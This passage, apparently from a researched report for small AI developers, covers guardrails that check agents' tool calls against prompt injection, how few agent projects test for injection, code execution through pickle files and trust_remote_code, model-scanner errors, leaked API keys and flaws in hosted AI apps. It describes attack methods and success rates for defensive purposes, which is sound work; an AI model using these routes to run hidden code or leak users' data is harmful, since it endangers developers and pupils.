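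Another kind of guardrail checks what the model is about to do rather than the wording of the text. Progent, a research system, compares each tool call with a set of rules and blocks any call the rules don't allow. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model and found that it lowered the attackers' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one handmade attack template on a weak model, so a stronger attacker might still get through. The approach is more promising than text filtering because an attacker who fools the model must still find an allowed action that does harm.

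Such checks can increase token use and reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Narisetty and colleagues cite reported figures for CaMeL, another system of this type, which used nearly three times as many tokens and completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Developers can place Progent between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent's code, although someone still has to make sure the rules are correct.

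The homework helper's makers may not need a separate product, because a server that returns only the logged-in pupil's chats already works this way. That rule would not stop the image attack, which leaks the pupil's own chats. Narisetty and colleagues likewise find that many action-checking systems are better at blocking harmful actions than at preventing leaks. To prevent that leak, the pair would also need Hipako's change to the display code. Both measures cost little and still work after an attacker has fooled the model.

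### How many projects test for attacks

For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for tests in 157 open-source AI agents on GitHub. In May 2026, each agent had at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or "like".

| Kind of test | Projects (of 157) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87% |
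| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 | 61% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team exercises | 78 | 50% |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5% |

Most of these projects tested their software, and well over half tested some security limits. The agent browser-use, for example, has tests that check that forbidden websites stay blocked and that passwords don't appear in the copy of a web page that the model reads. Very few projects tested how the agent behaved when someone tried to manipulate it.

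Dai and colleagues also report that 97.8% of the projects in which they found a specific weakness lacked prompt-injection tests. That percentage matches 44 of the 45 projects where they traced a path from untrusted text to an action. The 5% figure is the better guide to popular agents in general.

Even that figure may be slightly too low, because a developer who runs garak by hand may leave no trace of it in the project. But the sample includes agents from Google and OpenAI and leaves out obscure projects, so small developers probably test less than these figures suggest. Dai and colleagues did not check whether the tests and protections they counted worked.

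Protections were much more common than tests with hostile input. Of the 148 projects in which a model's output could lead to commands running on the computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation. Dai and colleagues found that these controls often covered one route to an action but missed another, a kind of gap that tests can reveal. They recommend writing tests that fail whenever someone removes a necessary protection.

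The homework helper's makers could write a test, without a scanner, to check whether one pupil can read another's chats. The test would log in as an invented pupil, request another pupil's chats directly from the tool that fetches them, and pass only if the server refused. It would need no model calls and could run after every change to the code, including changes made by a coding assistant.

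## Downloading models: file formats, scanners and warnings

Before the homework helper's makers have an application to test, loading the search model they downloaded could run a stranger's code on their laptop. Newer file formats and safer default settings remove much of this danger without any work by the developer. Scanner labels are less dependable, because scanners miss some harmful files and flag some harmless ones.

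### How loading a model runs code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, plus an architecture that defines how to combine them. PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building and running models, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object as it loads the file.

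Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains which instructions in a pickle file are dangerous. Some import a function, and another calls it with input from the file. Ordinary models need these instructions to rebuild their weights, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs any text as Python code. In Hugging Face's example, a program opens a file from a friend and reads the message intact, but the file also makes the program print a taunt. A real attacker could copy the developer's secrets instead, and the model might still work normally.

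A model whose weights are in a safe format can still come with harmful custom code. Some models have a new architecture that standard software can't build, so their creators upload Python files along with the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files if the developer adds `trust_remote_code=True` to the loading command. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code then has the same access to the computer as any other Python program the developer runs.

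Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2.1 million model repositories, or 1.7%. They counted any repository that had a custom-code tag or contained certain Python files, so some of the models may load without the custom code. But they include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, and nearly two-thirds are text-generation models, the kind many small developers want.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores a short description of the file's contents followed by the weights as raw numbers, with no code to run. Hugging Face says the security company Trail of Bits has audited the format. The file doesn't include the model's architecture. The developer's software library already includes common architectures, but a new one may require trust_remote_code. A safe format also doesn't guarantee that the weights are trustworthy, since someone could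 train a search model to favour particular pages.

| What the developer loads | Can the author's code run? |
|---|---|
| Pickle file in PyTorch, weights_only=False | Yes, by design |
| Pickle file in PyTorch, weights_only=True | Only through a flaw in the loader |
| Keras file, safe_mode=False | Yes, by design |
| Keras file, safe_mode=True | Only through a flaw in the checks |
| Safetensors file with a standard architecture | No |
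| Any model with trust_remote_code=True | Yes, if the repository includes code |

### Settings called "safe"

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular frameworks save and load models. Six of the 13 options it lists can run arbitrary code by design. The others restrict what a file may contain or require the developer to get the model's architecture separately.

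The researchers then looked for flaws in two tools whose makers promoted them as safe ways to load a complete model. These were the safe_mode setting in the Keras framework and Skops, a format for models built with the scikit-learn library. They found three new vulnerabilities in each, and all six allowed a model file to run an attacker's code.

Both tools store the model's design in JSON, a plain-text format that can't run by itself. But they turn that text back into working code, and their checks on this step were incomplete. The ONNX format allows only a fixed set of operations, which leaves an attacker fewer options. It is also less flexible, and scikit-learn recommends it only for running a finished model.

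In one case, Keras ignored safe_mode without warning when it opened files in its older format. Google's security team at first declined to fix this. It told the researchers not to rely on safe_mode for that level of protection and conceded that it was "maybe a poor name". Keras's developers then fixed the problem. Both projects have now released fixes for all the flaws, but these protect only people who update. After Keras published the first fix, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

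The researchers also tested how such names affect users. Without revealing that the survey was about security, they asked practitioners to rate how comfortable they would be running four short loading commands. Of the 62 people who responded, the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models before.

| Loading command | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about code execution (of 53) |
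|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode=False | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe_mode=True | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | 7.0 | 13 |

Feeling safer with safe_mode on is partly reasonable, because it blocks the simplest attack. But only eight people still worried about code execution with it on, and four of them were security specialists.

The setting's name may also be a useful warning when the setting is off. Keras and PyTorch can then both run any code in the file, but 44 people worried about this in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch, possibly because "safe_mode=False" sounds dangerous while "weights_only=False" sounds like a technical detail. The commands differ in other ways, and the sample is small, so the name may not explain the whole gap.

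### From upload to label

Suppose the homework helper needs a search model that a stranger has uploaded to Hugging Face. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face has documented scanning. ClamAV, an antivirus program, checks the file for known malware but doesn't cover attacks through pickle. A second scan lists everything a pickle file would import, without running it, and highlights suspicious entries. A third looks for secrets that the uploader included by mistake. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages describe two more scanners, from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI.

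The website shows these results beside the file, along with an overall label that matches the most severe result. If no scanner reports a problem, the label is "Safe".

Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. The scan relies on a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous, so it can miss dangerous functions that aren't on it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two models on the site that had got past the scan.

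An allowlist instead permits only approved functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a free tool that adds this check to a Python program with one line of code, though the homework helper's makers would have to know that the tool exists. The check can stop new attacks, but it may also block a harmless model that uses an unusual function.

Next, the pair add a loading command to their program. It downloads the file and opens it on their laptop without showing them the label. If a coding assistant writes the command, they may never visit the page where the label appears. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) propose that download commands warn developers about flagged models or ask for approval first.

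### Two harmful files labelled "Safe"

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded 11 files to see how its scanners would label them. Seven were harmful, including one for each of the six new vulnerabilities, and four were harmless.

| Files | "Unsafe" | "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 harmful | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both harmful files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format. Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a secure way to share models, but none of its scanners supported it. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" and JFrog's reported "not a model", and the website combined these results into a "Safe" label. A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate. The file with no final label got stuck in JFrog's queue, even after the researchers uploaded it again.

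The two harmless files labelled "Unsafe" contained a Lambda layer, a part of a Keras model that can hold custom code. The layer did nothing in these files. Protect AI's scanner flagged them as suspicious, and JFrog's flagged them as unsafe.

The scanners also disagreed about harmful files. Protect AI's caught one of the new Keras attacks that JFrog's missed, and JFrog's caught a harmful Lambda layer that Protect AI's missed. Hugging Face therefore caught more attacks by using the most severe result, but one scanner's false alarm was enough to mark a file as unsafe.

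The researchers tested only 11 files, six of which carried attacks they had just discovered, so these results should not be read as error rates. The companies may also have improved their scanners since the test in 2025. Still, the researchers ran the test several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public and did nothing to disguise the files, so an attacker could have done the same.

### What a flag proves

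A flag can mean that a scanner found an attack, or only that the file can run code. Hugging Face notes on its JFrog page that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". "Unsafe" fairly describes a file that can run unseen code, but many developers will take it to mean that someone has planted malware.

Siddiq and colleagues' results show that a scanner can flag a repository without finding evidence of an attack. They used YARA, a tool that searches for patterns typical of malware, to scan the repositories that contain custom code. It flagged 7% of those on Hugging Face, but 83% of the matches there only identified a file format for 3D graphics. Bandit, which looks for risky programming habits, flagged 7.7%, and more than three-quarters of its findings were about a common statement that programmers use to check their assumptions.

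Even a scanner that looks only for real attacks can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 model files, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the scanner catches 95% of harmful files but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true rate of harmful files.) The scanner would flag 95 of the 100 harmful files and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 11 would be correct.

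If *b* is the share of files that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful files that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on how rare attacks are. This table keeps *d* at 95%:

| Harmful files | Wrongly flagged harmless files | Correct flags per 100,000 files | False alarms per 100,000 files | Share of flags that are correct |
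|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Developers should still take such a flag seriously. In the first example, it raises the chance that a file is harmful from 0.1% to 9%, which is far too high for a laptop that holds secrets. A false alarm does little harm to the homework helper's makers, who can usually choose another search model, but it does more harm to the person who published the harmless model. Digregorio and colleagues also warn that, over time, people who see many false alarms will stop paying attention to warnings.

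A clean result is also useful if the scanner can read the file. Of the 98,906 files that the scanner doesn't flag, five are harmful, so the risk falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. If the scanner doesn't support the format, as with Skops in the 2025 test, a clean result leaves the risk at one in 1,000.

Adding a second scanner of the same quality can help or hurt, depending on how the hub combines the results. If the scanners make mistakes independently and the hub shows a warning when either one flags a file, it catches nearly every harmful file, but only 5% of warnings are correct. If both must flag the file, 90% of warnings are correct, but the hub misses about ten of the 100 harmful files. Real scanners often make the same mistakes, as both companies' scanners did with the harmless Lambda layers, so two flags are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

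### Flagged models in open-source projects

To look for flagged models in other people's software, Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%), in a total of 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

The 22.1% figure is the share of flagged models that somebody mentions, not the share of projects that use one. The 5,040 repositories are about 0.1% of the 4.3 million AI-related repositories that GitHub counted in 2025. The search would have missed private code and any program that assembles the model's name at runtime.

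The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny test model made by Hugging Face, which developers mainly use for automated software tests. It is very unlikely to be an attack. The second most mentioned model classifies text as positive or negative, and has 594 mentions in 449 repositories and more than 655,000 downloads. Other people have built 24 models from it, only four of which have moved to safetensors. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of the 24, so a developer who chose one might see no warning.

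The researchers relied on the database's verdicts and did not check whether the files contained harmful code. They call all of these models "vulnerable", which is reasonable if the word means that loading them could run code, but their findings do not show that thousands of projects have installed malware.

A mention of a model also doesn't prove that a program loads it, so the researchers examined the loading commands in a smaller set of Python files, leaving out test files. They found 553 cases where a program loaded a flagged model without protection against the reported problem. In 272 of these, the developer used a loading function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard. In 48 cases, the developer turned on trust_remote_code. They found no recurring pattern of code that checked where a model came from or whether someone had altered it.

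The count of 553 is probably too high for projects with up-to-date software. It includes PyTorch commands that don't mention weights_only and Keras commands that don't mention safe_mode. Recent versions of both frameworks turn these protections on by default, so leaving out the setting is dangerous mainly in projects that still run old versions.

### The trust_remote_code switch

Developers have to rely more on their own judgement when assessing custom code, because most scanners of model files do not examine it. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, the pickle scanner and two similar tools on their collection, and none flagged anything in the code that runs when a model loads. That result is not reassuring, since these tools mainly inspect saved model files.

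The researchers also compared the protections on five platforms as of October 2025:

| Platform | Who can publish | Automatic scanning | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | Several scanners | On the website |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | After download |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | None documented | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose work maintainers approve | None documented | None documented |
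| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | In the documentation and when loading |

Hugging Face had the most protections of the five platforms, but the ready-made code on a model's page did not mention the risk of trust_remote_code, so a developer could copy it and miss the warning. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm an organisation's identity but do not mean anyone has audited its code. None of the platforms ran custom code in a fully isolated environment.

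By default, PyTorch Hub now asks for confirmation before downloading and running code from an untrusted repository, according to a copy of the release notes, *pypi torch 2.11.0*. Previously, the default was to print a warning and run the code anyway. The prompt at least makes developers stop, but those who don't understand the question may agree to it anyway.

Many developers misunderstand settings such as trust_remote_code, which allows a model author's code to run on their computer. Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 discussions of these settings on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face. Some people thought trust_remote_code only allowed the software to read information about a model. Others didn't know which files would run or whether they would be isolated from the rest of the computer. Some assumed the setting worked the same way for every model.

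Another mistake was to confuse trusting code with choosing a version of it. A developer can "pin" a model, which means always loading one particular version from the repository's history. This protects against harmful code that the author, or someone who has stolen the author's password, could add later. But the pinned version may itself be harmful, so the developer still has to decide whether to run its code.

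In many of the discussions, developers said little about security and complained that models failed to load, that error messages were unclear or that they couldn't tell where to put the setting. To developers with these problems, trust_remote_code=True can look like just another fix. The collection can't show how common each misunderstanding is, because people who understand a setting have less reason to ask about it.

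Hugging Face advises developers to load models from people and organisations they trust. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners, who commonly chose models from leading technology companies because the training data was clean and the models were easy to adapt. A well-known publisher is also less likely to plant malware, but its reputation gives no protection if someone takes over its account.

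### Safetensors and the limits of invitations

Safetensors and PyTorch's weights_only setting offer a rough test of whether advice or safe defaults work better. At first, safetensors spread mainly by invitation. Hugging Face built a tool that converted a PyTorch file to safetensors and sent the model's owner a request to add the new version, which the owner only had to accept.

In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) collected more than 43,000 of these requests, made up to August 2024. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93% of the requests they received, so the requests were usually workable when the recipient knew and trusted the tool.

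Owners who left a request open hadn't necessarily refused it. Anyone could ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received proposals they hadn't asked for, and some had probably abandoned their projects. Others had good reasons to hesitate. In the few requests with a real discussion, developers wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported files that failed to load or gave worse results. One developer valued safetensors mainly because it loaded faster, which suggests convenience may persuade people who don't care much about security.

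The invitations still mattered for older models. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and whose owners had updated them in 2024. The conversion tool was responsible for 95.7% of the changes that added a safetensors file. But nearly all the repositories that accepted a conversion also kept the old PyTorch file, so the conversion makes no difference to a program that loads the old file by name.

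By April 2026, safetensors had become the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The announcement describes "tens of thousands of models" as using it. That is few compared with the more than two million models on the site, and the phrase is probably loose. The announcement gives no percentage, so the current share of models in the safer format remains unclear.

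Written advice is out of date. In July 2026, Hugging Face's page on pickle still described safetensors as an experiment and invited readers to discuss making PyTorch's loading safer by default, a change PyTorch had already made. A beginner reading the page would learn how pickle attacks work but could think the main remedies were unfinished.

### PyTorch's safer default

For years, PyTorch's loading command ran any code in a pickle file unless the developer set weights_only=True. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that this setting would become the default in version 2.6, after warnings that began with version 2.4. According to PyTorch's documentation, the setting limits the loader to what it needs to rebuild weights and a few basic kinds of data, and prevents it from importing anything else.

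If the homework helper's makers install a current version of PyTorch and copy a loading command from an old tutorial, they get the protection even if they have never heard of pickle. The change also broke some existing programs, as PyTorch had warned, and developers could fix them by turning the protection off.

Some developers did propose turning off the protection. On GitHub, vviitani-amd suggested adding weights_only=False to a project so that it would work as before. Another user, ahmetozer27, proposed the same change in *Fix torch checkpoint loading* and quoted PyTorch's error message, which lists turning off the protection as the first option. According to the message, this "will likely succeed" but can let the file run code, and developers should do it only with a file from a trusted source. A developer in a hurry may miss these warnings because they come after "will likely succeed".

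Two proposals are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that one developer can remove the default protection for everyone who later installs the project. PyTorch could reduce this risk by listing the safer fix first.

Safe defaults also depend on sound code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an error in the weights_only loader and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. A specially made file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code even with the protection on. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of the operating system as vulnerable, including one based on version 2.6. Developers who had upgraded only far enough to get the safer default therefore needed another update.

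The two changes can't be compared fairly, because Hugging Face asked publishers to add a file, whereas PyTorch changed what happens on users' computers. Nobody has measured how many projects now load models safely. But PyTorch's approach does not depend on thousands of publishers answering a request. The two approaches may also merge, since Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors within PyTorch. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, two people from Hugging Face describe the goal as a safe format "everywhere by default".

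These defaults don't protect a developer who turns on trust_remote_code for a harmful model. The homework helper's makers can avoid that decision by choosing a search model that has a safetensors file and loads without custom code. This should rule out few candidates, because fewer than 2% of the repositories on Hugging Face include custom code. If the only suitable model is an old pickle file, they can keep the protection on and try the model first on a rented computer that holds no secrets.

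## Guidance from hosting, API and agent-building platforms

Hugging Face and Google, which host the homework helper and run its language model, both publish security advice, and the settings they choose can make that advice unnecessary or ineffective. Their advice on API keys is mostly sound, but some of it comes after the step where developers make the mistake it is meant to prevent. Developers on both platforms have also exposed keys while following the instructions.

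Guidance helps a beginner most when it appears at the step where mistakes happen, names the danger, supplies working code or settings, and explains what the developer and the platform are each responsible for. A message that blocks an upload, identifies the line containing the key and links to the page where the key should be stored meets nearly all of these criteria, while general advice such as "Keep your keys safe" meets none.

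### Instructions for Hugging Face Spaces and the Gemini API

Hugging Face's hosting service is called Spaces, and each application on it is a Space. Hugging Face tells developers to enter keys on the Space's Settings page instead of writing them into their code. The program reads each key from an environment variable, a named value stored outside the code.

The setting is simple, but beginners may learn about it too late. A 2025 version of Hugging Face's guide to managing Spaces from Python introduced secrets only after the step at which the app "should already be running", so someone who followed it in order could have published a key before reaching the advice. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* page gives an example of the mistake, a program with a key written into it, but doesn't show a corrected version.

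Questions on the company's forum show where people get stuck. KushwanthK, in *How to manage user secrets and API Keys?*, couldn't find where to enter a key. A reply listed the steps and suggested adding them to the documentation. Giustiniano had a Space that was only a static web page and wanted its JavaScript to read a secret. Another user explained that such a page can't hide a key, so it needs a separate server program to hold the key and pass requests on.

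Google covers this case in its instructions for Gemini API keys and warns developers never to put a key in a web or mobile app's own code. It also gives commands for storing a key on Windows, macOS and Linux, steps for restricting what a key can do, and a checklist for leaks. This is the better of the two guides, but its sample code contradicts its advice. Google recommends environment variables and discourages hardcoding the key, yet every complete program on the page has a placeholder for the key in the code, so a beginner who copies the first one and fills it in will hardcode the key.

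| | Hugging Face Spaces | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage | Settings page | Environment variables, or a secret manager for a public product |
| Leaked keys | Scan of each upload, then an email if the key works | Blocking of leaked keys that Google detects, plus a checklist |
| Spending limits | Basic hosting is free; by default the developer pays for faster hardware | Monthly cap on each account, plus optional caps on projects |
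| Prompt injection | Absent from the advice on secrets | Absent from the advice on keys |
| Data retention | The app must delete its own temporary files | Developers need a paid tier to keep prompts out of product improvement |
| Division of duties | The developer must act on the email | The developer pays for overspending before a project cap takes effect |

Nearly every Gemini developer needs the instructions for getting an API key, but a developer who reads only those will learn nothing about prompt injection. The data terms are just as easy to miss. Google tells developers to use a paid tier if they want to ensure that it doesn't use their prompts and answers to improve its products. The homework helper's makers can build and test the whole program on a free account without seeing that condition.

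Agent-building platforms make data harder to track because they combine the model, the database and other services behind one interface. Eight of the 28 developers in the study by Zhang and colleagues mainly used such platforms, including Coze, n8n and Dify, while 13 wrote their own programs or called an API directly. Participants asked for step-by-step guides with privacy reminders and a plain statement of what counts as private information. One wanted a separate connection for requests whose data the platform would not use, similar to what Google offers paying customers.

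### From a leaked key to a bill

Suppose the homework helper's makers write their Gemini key into the main program file and upload it to a public Space. Hugging Face scans the upload, tests whether the key works and emails them if it does. By then, anyone can read the file, and the email doesn't remove the key. The makers get no email if a network error makes the test fail or if they have turned such emails off.

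A stranger copies the key and uses it to run their own requests, which Google charges to the pair. The cost of the theft depends largely on the account's spending limits. In April 2026, Google capped monthly spending at $250 for accounts that had just started paying and at $2,000 for those that had paid $100 and had made their first payment at least three days earlier. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, accounts move up automatically as they grow, so a thief can spend more as the helper becomes more popular.

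The pair can set a lower cap on their project. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that such a cap takes about ten minutes to work and that developers pay for anything spent in the meantime. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes a developer whose stolen Gemini key led to $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. At that average rate, ten minutes would cost about $285. The delay is a flaw, but a $20 cap would still have limited the bill to about $305.

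In *Pre-paid / Credit-based Billing Model for Gemini API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user called the delay an unacceptable risk for independent developers and students and asked for prepaid credit like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A prepaid balance limits the loss to the money already in the account, unless the account refills automatically. Google's billing page describes prepaying as a way to join the paid tiers.

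A spending cap stops the charges from a stolen key, but the thief still has the key. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that caps reset at the start of each budget period, usually a month, and that the service then works again. If developers wait for the reset without replacing the key, the thief can use it again.

Google's checklist for leaked keys advises developers to create a new key and update the application before disabling the old one, so that the application stays online. That order suits a business with paying customers. But two people running a homework helper should disable the leaked key first, because an hour offline would harm them less than an hour of theft.

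Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that a thief with a working key can also open files the project's owner has stored through the Gemini API. If the helper stores worksheets there, the thief can download them. The thief can't use this key to read the chats in the pair's own database, but could read them with a database password from the same program file.

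Leaks like this are common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. New secrets of all kinds in public GitHub code changes rose 34%, to about 28.6 million, but the number of public code changes rose 43%. Leaks of all kinds therefore became about 6% rarer per change, while leaks of AI secrets became about 27% more frequent. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and its totals don't show how many keys still worked or how many belonged to small developers. But 54% of the people who uploaded code to GitHub in 2025 had never done so before, and many of them had probably never handled a key.

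GitHub's Push Protection stops an upload if it recognises a secret, which is better timing than Hugging Face's email. But it can miss keys it doesn't recognise, and GitGuardian reports that keys from newer companies are much more likely to get through. People trying out new AI services will have keys of this kind.

### Google's public keys

Developers can also expose a key by following a platform's advice. Leon, of the security company Truffle Security, describes how Google told developers for over a decade that keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. Google instructed them to paste a Maps key into a web page's public code. This was reasonable at the time, because the key mainly showed Google which project to bill.

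Google then gave the same keys, if unrestricted, access to Gemini whenever someone switched it on in the keys' project, and sent no warning. If the homework helper's makers had put a map of local libraries on their website in 2023 and later switched on Gemini in the same project, any visitor could have copied a working Gemini key from the page.

Leon and colleagues searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Some belonged to banks, security companies and Google itself. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that someone could easily enable Gemini billing on a key that was already public.

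When Truffle Security reported the problem in November 2025, Google first replied that the keys were working as intended. In December, after seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug. In January it changed the classification to privilege escalation, a flaw that gives someone more access than they should have. Truffle Security benefits from attention to leaked keys because it makes TruffleHog, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, but Google's own classification and repairs confirm the fault.

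The cost to developers is less certain. Besides the $82,000 theft, Truffle Security heard from a small business with a $10,000 bill and from a developer who reported a $1 million bill. These are the victims' own accounts, and Truffle Security doesn't show that each theft began with an old public key.

Google changed its API keys so that new ones from Google AI Studio, its website for Gemini developers, work only with Gemini by default. On 19 June 2026, the Gemini API began refusing old keys that had no restrictions, and Google set a September date for refusing all keys of the old type. In a forum post titled *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a developer whose new key didn't work with Google's Python kit asked for the old type back. The reply explained that Google was moving to more secure keys and invited reports of compatibility problems.

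Better documentation could hardly have prevented this. Developers had no reason to reread the Maps instructions years after following them correctly, and only Google knew it had changed what the keys could do.

### Flaws in 972,546 hosted applications

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public AI applications, of which 938,602 were on Hugging Face, 25,340 on Replicate and 8,604 on ModelScope. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the researchers collected the applications' code and, where possible, the packaged software. They searched both automatically for five kinds of threat. They left out prompt injection because they were studying the platforms rather than the models.

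| Threat | Example | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed access control | A password check with the password in the application's own code | 65 |
| Unsafe reuse of names and code | A web address that a stranger could claim if the owner deleted the application | 438,967 |
| Poor checks on input | An outdated version of Gradio, a toolkit for building app pages, with known flaws | 139,475 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Keys written into the code or packaged files | 4,846 |
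| Cryptojacking | A hidden program that mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computer | 43 |

The largest numbers measure exposure rather than harm. An application may use an old version of Gradio with a flaw that nobody can reach in that application. A stranger can take over an application's web address only after the owner deletes the application, and the takeover matters mainly if another website still displays the content at that address. Gu and colleagues found 152 websites that displayed Hugging Face applications. Nine of those sites pointed to deleted applications that an attacker could replace.

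Hugging Face's scanner had not kept keys out of public code. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the scanner misses many keys, but some owners may have ignored an email about their keys.

Other developers entered their keys on the Settings page, as Hugging Face advises, but leaked them when their programs printed them to the application's running log, for instance while reporting an error. Hugging Face hides the log button from visitors, but the researchers found that any user could still obtain the log of any public application. Hugging Face masked only its own access tokens in these logs, whereas GitHub's build service automatically hides every secret that a developer has registered. ModelScope lets only an application's administrators read its log.

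The researchers' tool flagged 936 applications for this kind of leak. They checked 500 of them and confirmed 94, which suggests about 176 real leaks in total, or one in every 750 Hugging Face applications that use secrets. In their list of contributions, they nevertheless describe all 936 as credential leaks.

The tool may also have missed many leaks. The researchers examined 100 high-risk applications that it had not flagged and found two more. They consider this a low rate, but about 30,000 unflagged applications both use secrets and write logs. If 1% of those leaked secrets, that would add 300 cases, more than the tool found.

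Logs can expose users as well. The tool flagged 9,372 applications that appeared to record what people typed. The text included prompts for a language model in 5,755 of these, passwords or keys in 138, and personal medical details in 62. If the homework helper's makers print each question to see why an answer went wrong, pupils' questions go into the log.

Mistakes spread when developers copy an application. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official tool for training models, had 32,678 public copies. Its default settings write access tokens to the log, and if the owner of a copy turns on a remote editing mode, a stranger could use a logged token to take control. One of Replicate's official applications contained one of the company's access tokens, and the same token appeared in 76 other applications. Some copies now start out safer because Hugging Face makes a copied Space private by default and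 has the new owner enter the secrets again.

Hugging Face fixed several of the faults, though Gu and colleagues don't list which, and paid them $2,369 in rewards. The logs were still accessible when they wrote the paper. They also found 27 applications with hidden code that let an attacker in or did other harm, and the platforms had removed eight of them.

Hugging Face's *Spaces Changelog* lists another improvement from March 2026, a "protected" setting that lets the public use an application while its code stays private. This setting would hide a key a beginner had written into the code, but Hugging Face offers it only on paid plans, and beginners are likely to start on a free one.

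### Problems that developers report

Leaked keys at least have known remedies. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied the wider range of security problems that developers discuss on Hugging Face and GitHub. They used keyword searches and a text classifier to collect 312,868 security posts from 4,636 projects. They then read 753 of the posts closely and counted the problems and solutions. One post could contain several of each.

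| Subject | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Software and its set-up | 945 | 369 |
| Outside packages and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The two columns don't match exactly, because a solution of one kind can fix a problem of another. For example, developers proposed checking the size and format of images to stop an attack that uses altered images to fool a model. Even so, the posts contain very few solutions that directly address models or data.

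Nguyen and colleagues define security broadly. The most frequent group of problems, with 325 mentions, involves incompatible files and software that crash a program, which many developers would consider an ordinary fault. The projects also include well-known ones such as TensorFlow, so the counts do not reflect small developers alone. The classifier was fairly reliable, and the researchers discarded the 13% of its picks that were not about security.

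Insecure settings were another common subject. In one discussion of ComfyUI, a program for generating images, a developer reported that users had exposed more than 1,000 copies to the internet by adding a setting they didn't understand. Platforms can prevent such mistakes with a warning or a safe default.

Developers can't fix some other problems themselves. Some people using a Llama model reported that answers from an API seemed to contain other users' data. Customers can't inspect the service, so only the company running it can determine whether this happened. Others found that a prompt-injection detector missed attacks containing spelling mistakes. Developers mostly responded to model problems by rewording prompts or adding filters. For data problems, they suggested little beyond removing personal details and adding guardrails.

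### Build-time checks, attack tests and traceable outputs

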